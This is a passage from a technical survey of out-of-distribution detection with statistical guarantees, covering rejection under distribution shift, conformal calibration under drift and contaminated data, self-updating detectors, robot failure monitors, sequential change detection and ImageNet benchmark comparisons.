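When the algorithm stops, $h$ mislabels at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch. If it mislabelled more, the true rule would qualify as $c$, and the algorithm would have continued. Rejectron also rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution, because it never rejects a training example and uses at most $1/\epsilon$ classifiers from a class of limited flexibility.

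In the third batch above, with $\epsilon = 5\%$, Rejectron would turn the line 1.8 degrees one way and reject about 6% of the batch, then turn it 1.8 degrees the other way and reject about another 6%. It would classify the remaining 88%, and reject about 2% of inputs from the training distribution.

For lines through the origin, the theorem requires about 79,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs. With 99% probability, the algorithm then flags at most 5% of future inputs from the training distribution, and at most 10% of future test inputs are both accepted and mislabelled. Because the 10% is a share of all test inputs, an algorithm that accepts only a tenth of them could mislabel every input it accepts.

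A version of the guarantee holds even when an opponent who knows the classifier chooses the test set and can change inputs without limit, whereas the certificates in the previous section covered only small changes. But the opponent cannot change the correct labelling rule, and noise weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier has an error of $\eta$ on both distributions, then in some cases no method can push the combined rate of errors and false alarms below order $\sqrt\eta$, which is 10% for $\eta = 1\%$, ignoring constant factors.

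Step 2 can also be very slow, because finding the best classifier in a class is computationally hard even for simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting individual inputs when the training distribution is unrestricted. If a batch learner tends to accept batches of $m$ training inputs and reject batches of $m$ test inputs, then replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time must lower the chance of acceptance by order $1/m$ at some step. That step provides a weak test for a single input, and combining many weak tests gives a detector that rejects individual inputs.

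An efficient batch learner for halfspaces would therefore also solve older learning problems that had no known efficient solution when the paper appeared in May 2026. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if, before receiving the batch, the learner can request the correct label of any point it chooses. With images, however, it might request labels for artificial pictures that nobody could label.

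Rejecting single inputs can be faster when the training distribution is known. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that compares inputs with the same predicted label and looks for polynomials whose averages are much larger on the batch than in training. It rejects the inputs where such a polynomial is large, then repeats. For rules made of $s$ alternative combinations of yes-or-no features, the running time falls from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. Both exponents exceed 30 for $s = 1{,}000$ before constants, so neither algorithm is practical at that size. The filter also gives a batch test that must accept when the two distributions are close. This guarantee is more useful than the original completeness condition, which applies only when the distributions are identical, because scans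 from two machines never have exactly the same distribution.

### Using observed failures as evidence

A robot's success can often be measured, so there is no need to assume a simple class of classifiers. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a shift as OOD only if it raises the average cost of the robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions. Each trial has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a failed grasp.

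They first compute an upper limit $\bar C$ on the policy's average cost in the training distribution. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which adds a penalty to the training cost that grows with how far training has moved from a distribution over policies fixed beforehand. After $n$ trials in new environments with average cost $\hat C$, the detector declares a shift if

$$\hat C > \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

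The last term accounts for chance variation in the trials. The probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta'$ plus the probability that $\bar C$ is wrong.

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs and report $\bar C = 0.1$ with 99% confidence. (Their printed formula gives at least 0.14, so the 0.1 probably comes from a tighter version.) With $\delta' = 0.04$, the false-alarm probability is at most 5%. The detector then requires three failures in three trials, or six in ten, to declare a shift. When the arm had to grasp bowls instead, the detector declared a shift after four trials in simulation and three on the real robot. The theorem assumes that the number of trials is chosen in advance, so a team that checks after every trial needs a correction (see the section on drift).

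The method can also classify the new environments as no worse than the training ones, using a lower limit on the training cost. Farid and colleagues bound the probability that it does so when the new environments are in fact worse. But the detector can also output "unknown", so this bound does not limit how often a harmful shift goes unreported. For the grasping policy, the lower limit cannot exceed 0.1. At the same confidence level, the robot would therefore need at least 161 trials without a failure before the detector could classify the new environments as no worse.

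In simulated drone flights, the maximum softmax probability also raised alarms for shifts that did not affect performance, while the cost-based detector did not. But the cost-based detector needs failures to occur first, which is unacceptable for a power grid. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead use only a physical system's operating conditions, such as electrical loads, to test whether it stays within a safety limit. A network trained on past conditions and outcomes turns each set of conditions into a short vector, and the test compares the new vectors with a reference distribution. The test's validity depends on the assumption that the shift changes only the share of unsafe conditions, and not the distribution of vectors among the safe conditions or among the unsafe ones. A new way for the grid to fail could violate this assumption, and the operating conditions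 alone might not reveal the violation.

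## Keeping a guarantee valid when the data drift

A threshold calibrated on past data bounds the false alarm rate only while new ID inputs resemble the calibration examples. Suppose the scores of animal photographs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the detector flags the lowest 5%. If a new camera lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 12.6% of photographs. The operator may mistake the extra false alarms for a rise in outliers.

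Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this error in 96 combinations of datasets and image, text or document encoders. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, detectors calibrated on training data averaged 19.4%, while those calibrated on held-out test data averaged 10.0%. The features had a different spread in the two sets. Correcting only the features' averages did not help, but correcting both averages and spreads, using their true values, removed about 75% of the excess.

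The drift in this experiment is between the training and test parts of benchmark collections, so a team that keeps a separate calibration set would avoid it at release. The same error can appear later if the source of the inputs changes, as it did in the email tests of Bista and colleagues.

### Outliers in the calibration data

Recalibrating on recent inputs seems the obvious repair, but recent inputs include outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove what this does to a conformal threshold. Let the calibration set contain $n_0$ inliers and $n_1$ outliers, and let $c$ be the average share of these outliers that score below the threshold. Then

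$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(c-\alpha).$$

With 970 inliers, 30 outliers, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $c = 90\%$, the bound on the false alarm rate is 2.4%. The outliers take up the lowest ranks and push the threshold down, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer outliers. Contamination mainly reduces detection power, since the bound would be only 5.15% even if none of the 30 outliers scored below the threshold.

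Deleting the lowest-scoring calibration inputs is risky because some of them are inliers. Bashari and colleagues' method, Label-Trim, has a person label the 50 lowest-scoring inputs and removes only the confirmed outliers. The table shows averages over six image experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data, 3% contamination and a target of 1%.

| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to the first row |
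|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Lowest 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| Only the inliers among 50 randomly chosen, labelled inputs | 0% | 0 |

The last detector never raises an alarm because the smallest p-value it can compute from 50 examples is 1/51, or about 2%. The theorem for Label-Trim requires the number of labels to be at most $\alpha(n+1)$, so using 50 labels at a 1% target requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) gives a general condition for trimming without labels. The trimming rule must delete outliers more often than inliers, and its choice of which inliers to delete must be unrelated to their detection scores. Deleting the inputs with the lowest detection scores violates the second requirement.

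### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors also change their score during use. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of the test inputs that look most OOD and compares new inputs with it. Other methods add the most ID-looking inputs to a bank of ID examples. Neither kind uses labels, so both store some inputs by mistake. In what Balachandran calls self-poisoning, an ID input in the OOD dictionary makes similar ID inputs look like outliers, and the detector may then add those as well.

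Balachandran models the dictionary as an urn in which the balls already present influence the colour of the next one. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong entries, meaning ID inputs in the OOD dictionary, and let $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$ be the expected share of wrong entries among the next additions. If the detector adds $m$ entries and the dictionary then holds $n$, the average change in $\rho$ is

$$\frac{m}{n}\big(q(\rho)-\rho\big).$$

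The share of wrong entries in the dictionary settles where $q(\rho) = \rho$. If $b$ is below 1, this share is $a/(1-b)$, capped at 100%. With $a = 0.05$, it is 10% for $b = 0.5$ and 50% for $b = 0.9$. If $b$ is 1 or more, the share rises to 100% for any positive $a$.

Across all streams, the fitted values were $a = 0.048$ and $b = 0.947$, which predict a dictionary that is 91% wrong. This is an average, and the results differ widely between contamination rates.

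| Contamination rate | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted share of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1% contamination, $b$ is close to zero, so feedback explains almost none of the problem. The detector adds a fixed share of every batch to the OOD dictionary, even when the batch contains no outliers. If it adds 10% of a stream with 1% outliers, at least 90% of the additions are wrong. The runaway case, with $b$ above 1, did not occur for the OOD dictionary in any of the 96 settings.

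The damage was greatest in bursty streams, where outliers arrive in blocks separated by long stretches of ID inputs. With at most 10% outliers, the dictionary lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates. Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds and found a loss of 0.114. Detectors that updated an ID bank lost only 0.026.

These figures may not apply to *OODD* itself. Balachandran's version discards the oldest entries first, while *OODD* replaces entries with inputs that look more OOD, so real outliers may stay in its dictionary longer.

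### Admitting inputs only on fixed evidence

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, selects additions to the dictionary without using the dictionary's current contents. It computes each input's conformal p-value from a fixed score and a frozen reserve of ID examples, then converts the p-value $p$ into an e-value, $0.1\,p^{-0.9}$. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for inliers, so a large one is evidence of an outlier. WARDEN adds an input only if its e-value is at least 10, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.006. It may therefore add nothing from a batch without outliers.

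With 1,500 reserve examples and batches of 64, WARDEN adds at most about 0.62 ID inputs per batch on average, with 95% confidence over the choice of reserve. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the outliers. The bound on the share of wrong entries depends on how many outliers arrive. At 1% contamination, a batch contains 0.64 outliers on average, so even if WARDEN adds them all, the bound is about 49%. The measured share was at most 11.1% in the 4,800 main test runs.

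The proof assumes that new ID inputs are exchangeable with the reserve, so it no longer applies when the data drift. In the experiments, the reserve came from the test data, so it was up to date. For these features, leaving out the dictionary is also simpler and works better. With the dictionary, WARDEN caught 11 percentage points fewer outliers, in the median, than a detector that used only the original score with the full 10% false-alarm allowance.

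### Recalibrating without labels

For drift, Balachandran proposes a second method, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), which adjusts the threshold using unlabelled inputs.

1. Choose an upper limit $\pi'$ on the contamination rate $\pi$.
2. Collect the scores of $n$ recent inputs. Set the threshold so that it flags a share $\alpha(1-\pi') - \epsilon$ of them, where $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)} + 1/n$ allows for sampling error.
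3. Use this threshold for the next batch, then repeat with newer inputs.

With high probability, the detector flags at most a share $\alpha(1-\pi')$ of the stream. Even if every flagged input were ID, the detector would flag at most a share $\alpha(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)$ of the ID inputs, which is at most $\alpha$ when $\pi' \ge \pi$. For $\alpha = 10\%$, $\pi' = 5\%$, 4,000 recent inputs and $\eta = 0.05$, CDC flags 7.3% of the recent inputs, and the bound holds with probability at least 97.5% if $\pi' \ge \pi$. The bound requires the recent inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution as the next batch, but it requires no assumptions about the outliers.

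A team can set $\pi'$ by policy or let CDC estimate it. Without drift, half of ID inputs have a p-value above 0.5 against the old calibration set. If only 46% of recent inputs do, the estimated contamination rate is 1 − 0.46/0.5, or 8%, and CDC adds a margin for sampling error. Drift that lowers ID scores raises the estimate, which is safe, but outliers with p-values above 0.5 lower it. The proof requires the first effect to be at least as large as the second, which nobody can check without labels.

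Balachandran tested the estimated version in 1,695 cases with at most 10% outliers. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and reached at most 7.5%, against a target of 10%. In the median case, CDC caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled ID data, or 63% with new random seeds. The test included only cases in which the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. Drift had lowered the ID scores in these cases, and the estimate is safe when scores shift in that direction.

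Half of these cases had bursty streams, which violate the assumption of independent draws. CDC still met the target in all of them. A proof that allows for bursts of 100 inputs would need $\epsilon$ to be about 0.4 for a window of 4,000, and the detector could then never flag anything.

### Why drift and outliers can look the same

Some loss of detection power is unavoidable without labels. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations that produce identical unlabelled streams. In an example with $\alpha = 10\%$, $\pi = 5\%$ and 1,000 inputs, the "tail" is the score range that held the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs at release.

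- **Harmless drift:** all 1,000 inputs are ID, but more of them now score in the tail, 145 instead of 100.
- **Tail-like outliers:** 950 inputs are ID and follow the original distribution, so 95 score in the tail. The other 50 are outliers whose scores have the same distribution as those of the ID inputs in the tail. The tail again holds 145 inputs.

The scores have the same distribution in both situations, so a method without labels must treat the two situations alike. Under harmless drift it may flag at most 100 inputs. If it flags 100 of the 145 inputs in the tail, it catches on average 69% of the outliers in the second situation. With labels, it could flag all 145 in the second situation and catch every outlier, with 95 false alarms among 950 ID inputs, a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%.

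In general, a method that keeps false alarms at or below $\alpha$ under drift can catch at most a share

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the outliers in the worst case. For $\alpha = 10\%$, this limit is 92% at a contamination rate of 1% and 53% at 10%. CDC's median of 67% is close to the 69% limit at 5% contamination, but this does not make CDC nearly optimal. The limit applies to outliers that score exactly like the ID tail, and most benchmark outliers are easier to detect.

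### Labels during use

Labeling a few inputs can distinguish the two situations. If a person checks ten inputs from the tail, the chance of finding at least one outlier is zero in the first situation and 98.5% in the second.

Labels can also bound the miss rate while the detector is in use. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every flagged input and a small random share of accepted ones. (The "false positives" in the title are missed outliers.) If they label 20% of accepted inputs, each outlier found there counts as five. Suppose they find 90 outliers among the flagged inputs and two among the sampled accepted ones. The method then estimates that the detector missed ten of 100 outliers, a miss rate of 10%. It adjusts the threshold so that this estimate plus a margin for error stays below the target.

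Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also retrain the score on the outliers found. They prove that, with high probability, the miss rate stays below the target at all times once enough outliers have been labelled, as long as the distribution of outliers does not change. The proof covers a version that estimates the miss rate only from inputs collected after the latest retraining.

For a target miss rate of 5%, 95% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, this guarantee requires about 33,000 labelled outliers before the detector can accept its first input, and people must label every input until then. The experiments used a smaller margin that has no proof and requires only about 820 outliers at the same confidence setting. With this margin, the measured miss rate stayed below 5% while the outliers came from one source, but rose above 5% for a time when they changed to a kind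 more similar to ID data.

### False alarms per input and per run

A robot or vehicle checks its inputs many times during one task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run of 100 checks has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator whose robot stops at every alarm needs a limit on the share of normal runs that have any false alarm.

Conformal calibration can provide this limit by treating each run as one example. The detector records the most unusual score in each successful calibration run and sets its threshold from these scores. Checks within a run may depend on each other, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs, with higher scores being more unusual, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds the highest from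 those runs. A new successful run has at most a 1/20 chance of exceeding that score, so the false-alarm rate per run is at most 5% on average over calibration sets. About 14% of calibration sets of 19 runs would give a true rate above 10%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same method with a target of 10% per run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) first smooths the scores over 50 time steps. According to the latter paper, hardware wear, sensor drift or changes in operator behavior can invalidate the guarantee in deployment.

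Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses a monitor called STAC to check whether a robot policy's consecutive predictions agree. The policy repeatedly predicts several actions ahead, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. STAC measures how much the predicted distributions differ where they overlap and adds up the differences during the run. The total never falls, so its final value is also its maximum. Agia proves that the chance of any false alarm during a successful run is at most a chosen $\delta$, provided the run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

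Simulated tasks used 50 calibration runs, but a real chair-pushing task used only ten. With ten runs, the conformal limit cannot be lower than 1/11 (9.1%), but the threshold was meant to correspond to 5%. On the real task, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. It is less suited to a robot that confidently does the wrong thing, and in simulations dominated by such failures it detected 44% of them. Adding GPT-4o or Claude to judge the robot's progress from video raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The proof does not cover the combined monitor, and Agia gives no guarantee on missed failures.

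### Monitoring without a fixed end

A car's prediction system may run indefinitely, so any monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate per hour will eventually raise a false alarm. The usual guarantee is therefore a lower bound on the average time until the first false alarm. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) monitor the errors in a car's predictions of other vehicles' movements. These errors switch between a low and a high level in normal traffic, so a single large error is weak evidence that the data have shifted.

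Their method, DC-MMD, divides the errors into blocks of $m = 50$ time steps. For block $k$, it computes the distance $D_k$ between the distribution of pairs of consecutive errors and a reference distribution from ID data. It then updates a running total,

$$W_k = \max(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_k$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The offset $\zeta$ should make the total tend to fall in normal traffic. The average time to a false alarm is at least $m e^{qb}$ for some positive constant $q$, while the bound on the average detection delay grows only in proportion to $b$. A small increase in delay can therefore buy a much longer time between false alarms. The theorem does not give a value for $q$, so a team still has to choose $b$ by testing.

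Guo and Su's experiments do not fully match the theorem because they set $\zeta$ to the average distance for ID blocks, so the total does not tend to fall in normal traffic. The time to a false alarm would then grow roughly with $b^2$ instead of exponentially in $b$. A slightly larger $\zeta$ would fix this.

On three driving datasets, DC-MMD reduced the detection delay by 15–35% at a comparable average time to a false alarm. In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 time steps, against 26.9 for the next-best method. Guo and Su report an average time to a false alarm of about 2 in that comparison but give no unit, so we can't tell how often a driver would experience a false alarm.

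Another type of monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the next p-value will not be uniformly distributed. If the data don't shift, the bets are fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, even if the monitor checks after every input.

The robot test of Farid and colleagues fixes the number of trials in advance, so it needs a correction before a team can check it repeatedly. One correction gives check $t$ a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of the allowed false-alarm probability. These shares add up to 1, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm within the allowed limit. With this correction, the earliest possible alarm for their grasping robot comes after four failures in four trials instead of three in three.

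Ordinary conformal martingales rank each new score among all earlier ones, including those collected since the shift. As *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains, shifted inputs gradually start to look normal, and the evidence of a shift weakens. Conditional conformal martingales avoid this by comparing every score with a fixed reference set, as WARDEN does with its reserve. These martingales also subtract a penalty for the set's limited size.

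A fixed reference also makes the monitor react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) instead reweights the calibration data to match the new inputs and tests whether the weighted p-values are still not uniform. It may classify a moderate shift as harmful at first, when there are too few new inputs to estimate the weights, and as harmless once more have arrived.

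## Checking the assumptions and comparing with detectors that carry no guarantee

A guarantee applies to a detector only if its assumptions hold for the features the detector uses. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the results are evidence against the assumptions.

### Tests of the Gaussian assumption

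Morteza and Li support GEM's model of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance by citing earlier experiments and showing a two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 features. Such a plot can show whether classes form clusters, but not whether the clusters are Gaussian.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the assumption more directly. In high dimensions, nearly all vectors from one Gaussian have about the same length. For example, a vector of 512 independent standard Gaussian values has a length between 21.2 and 24.0 about 95% of the time. The features of SwinV2-B, a classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, varied in length far more than they would under a Gaussian model with the same means and covariance. The features also had more extreme values along single directions than a Gaussian would.

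To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein compared the covariance $\hat\Sigma_i$ of each class with the shared covariance $\hat\Sigma$. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_i u)^2\big], \qquad A_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_i - \hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $u$ is a random direction. This is the average squared relative difference between the two variances. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, so the variance of a class typically differed from the shared value by about half. For a vision transformer with a different training recipe, called "augreg", it was 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of about 22%. The lengths of this network's features were also roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

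The Mahalanobis score worked better on the network that fitted the model better. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it missed 31.3% of the outliers in one collection with the augreg transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B. With SwinV2-B, the score depended strongly on the length of the feature vector, so the detector accepted many outliers with short vectors, which plain black or single-colour images often produce.

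Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length one before computing the means and the covariance. For SwinV2-B, this reduced the variance measure to 0.12 and the miss rate on the same collection to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five collections of outliers, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks, two of them augreg transformers, did not benefit.

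However, a better Gaussian fit does not always improve detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted a Gaussian to each class of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. At each step, the model fitted the ID data less well but detection improved. The fit is a poor guide to the miss rate, though it matters for a claim that GEM reproduces the ID density or for a threshold calculated from the chi-squared distribution.

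A poor fit can also spread false alarms unevenly across classes. With SwinV2-B and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis score flagged ID test images from 634 of the 1,000 classes. If each of the 50 validation images per class had the same 5% chance of a false alarm, about 923 classes would have at least one. Mahalanobis++ raised the number to 728. A conformal threshold would keep the overall rate at 5% in both cases, but users who mostly submit images from the classes where false alarms are concentrated would see a higher rate.

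### ID images in the outlier collections

Many theorems assume that outliers come from outside the ID support. Common benchmarks violate this assumption because some of their "outliers" show ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier datasets commonly used with ImageNet and left out unclear cases.

| Collection | Share of images showing an ImageNet class |
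|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories coincide with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images contain an ID object in the background. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images and catches every true outlier would still appear to miss about 54% of Species. Such a benchmark can also give a better network a lower score because it recognizes a background object that a weaker one overlooks. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 outliers in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand. The miss rates of 31.3% and 58.2% above are for NINCO.

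The opposite error also occurs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier re-annotation had not assigned to any class. They confirmed that 655 of these, or 1.3% of the validation set, show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled "electric ray". If a team calibrates on the whole validation set and its detector detects 35% of the 655 images, the contamination formula of Bashari and colleagues lowers the bound on the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 4.6%. This loss is small, but the 655 images are also unusually difficult outliers.

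### Evidence on gaps in feature space

The zero-miss guarantee of nearest-neighbour detectors assumes a wide enough gap between ID features and outliers, which benchmark results can test. If the gap were wide enough, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images would miss no outliers. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour detectors with eight networks, the detectors missed between 75% and 92% of the 655 outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k. A smaller gap may exist, but using it would require a smaller threshold, which would raise the false alarm rate above 5% with the same training set.

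The gap assumption is much closer to holding for outliers that look less like the ID classes. With ConvNeXtV2-B, one of the networks Müller and Hein tested, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 6.5% of the iNaturalist plants but 40.9% of the NINCO images.

Li and colleagues also tested for separation by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and measuring its AUROC on new examples. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the AUROC was below 95% for ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, another cleaned collection. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method based on the features, but a linear classifier cannot establish that. If ID features filled a ball and outliers surrounded it at a distance, no linear classifier would separate them, but a threshold on distance from the ball's centre would.

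Their smaller experiment shows how features can lose the information needed to detect outliers. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could classify them without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When dogs were the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A team can use ID data to test the Gaussian shape, the shared covariance and the false-alarm rate. With fresh labelled examples, it can also check whether new ID inputs still resemble the calibration set. These tests don't show where outliers lie. Assuming that a gap separates outliers from ID data, that both have the same covariance, or that outliers are evenly spread means making a claim about unseen data, which known outliers can disprove but not confirm.

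### The original results for GEM and SAL

Morteza and Li compared GEM with four earlier scores on WideResNet-40, a small network by current standards. One of them, ODIN, modifies the softmax score to separate ID inputs from outliers more clearly. The figures are percentages, averaged over six collections of outliers.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
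|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| ODIN | 35.71 | 91.09 | 74.64 | 77.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 36.96 | 93.24 | 57.01 | 82.70 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| GEM | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

GEM's abstract reports an improvement of 16.57 percentage points over the energy score on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score, published three years before GEM, was 0.02 points better than GEM. Since GEM's sum over classes rarely changes a decision, the gain came from using features instead of logits, not from matching the ID density more exactly. On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers GEM missed was 4.2 percentage points higher than with the energy score, although GEM had the higher AUROC.

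SAL's results are far better because its training data include the same kind of outliers as its test data. For each of five outlier collections, Du and colleagues trained SAL on an unlabelled mixture of CIFAR-100 images and 10% outliers from that collection, then tested it on outliers from the same collection.

| Method, with CIFAR-100 as ID data | Training data | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | ID only | 59.63% |
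| ASH, the best ID-only method in the comparison | ID only | 42.81% |
| Outlier Exposure | ID and mixture | 18.89% |
| WOODS | ID and mixture | 7.80% |
| SAL | ID and mixture | 1.88% |

Outlier Exposure, an older method that trains the network to be uncertain about known outliers, had less than half the miss rate of the best ID-only detector when it was given the same mixture as SAL. Most of SAL's advantage over ID-only detectors therefore comes from the data. About 88% of SAL's average lead over WOODS, an earlier method designed for such mixtures, comes from one collection, Places365, where SAL missed 3.5% of scenes and WOODS missed 29.6%. SAL's classifier was 73.7% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.0% for the standard network, which had twice as many labelled examples.

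Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because they use small images and small networks. Pretraining has since improved even the old scores. Müller and Hein tested a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, they measured an average miss rate of 25.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 18.6% for Mahalanobis++. Their outliers included CIFAR-10 and other images close to the ID classes, which the earlier comparisons did not use.

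### Where detectors stand in late 2026

OpenOOD is a benchmark that standardizes tests of OOD detectors. Version 1.5 separates near-OOD datasets, whose images resemble the ID classes, from far-OOD datasets. When ImageNet is the ID data, the near-OOD datasets are usually SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O.

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on these and other collections. They also tested vision-language models, which turn images and text into vectors in one shared space. Such a model can classify an image by finding the class name with the most similar vector, without training on ImageNet. A method called NegLabel adds a long list of "negative" labels for things outside the ID classes. Its score is

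$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\text{sim}(x,\,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\text{sim}(x,\,c)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\text{sim}(x,\,m)/\tau}},$$

where $c$ runs over the ID names, $m$ runs over the negative labels, "sim" is the similarity between the image and a name, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.01. An image that resembles a negative label more than any ID name gets a low score.

The table gives miss rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The first two columns show the best of the 21 detectors for each collection. The other two show averages over eight vision-language models. One uses negative labels from the dictionary WordNet alone, and the other adds labels generated by GPT-5.4.

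| Outliers | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | NegLabel, WordNet | NegLabel, WordNet and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 35.3% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 66.3% | 53.6% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% | 57.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

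Replacing the older ResNet-50 with EVA02-L, a larger pretrained transformer, greatly reduces the miss rate on most collections. Part of this improvement may come from earlier training on the outlier classes. EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so its training data probably included labelled examples of those "unknown" classes. Under the learnability theorems, this counts as training on more than ID data.

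The first two columns are also optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues used the test outliers to choose the best detector for each collection, which a team cannot do when the outliers are unknown. However, some of the apparent misses are ID images. Using only hand-checked images from SSB-hard lowered EVA02-L's miss rate from 33.1% to 24.0%.

Near-OOD detection is far from solved. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of outliers. The best results came from vision-language models with negative labels that GPT-5.4 generated to be closely related to each ID class. This comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.4, because the annotators who named the outliers also saw its descriptions of the images.

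When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the outliers' correct names as negative labels, the average miss rate fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed 6.0%. The image vectors therefore contain most of the information for recognizing these outliers, but the detector needs their names to identify which differences are relevant.

### Rankings change between datasets and networks

Leading one benchmark is a weak reason to choose a detector, because the ranking often changes on other data. On CIFAR-100, the share of outliers missed was 17 percentage points lower with the Mahalanobis score than with the energy score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the opposite order for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID data. On three far-OOD collections, the energy score missed an average of 38.4% of outliers, compared with 62.9% for the Mahalanobis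 score.

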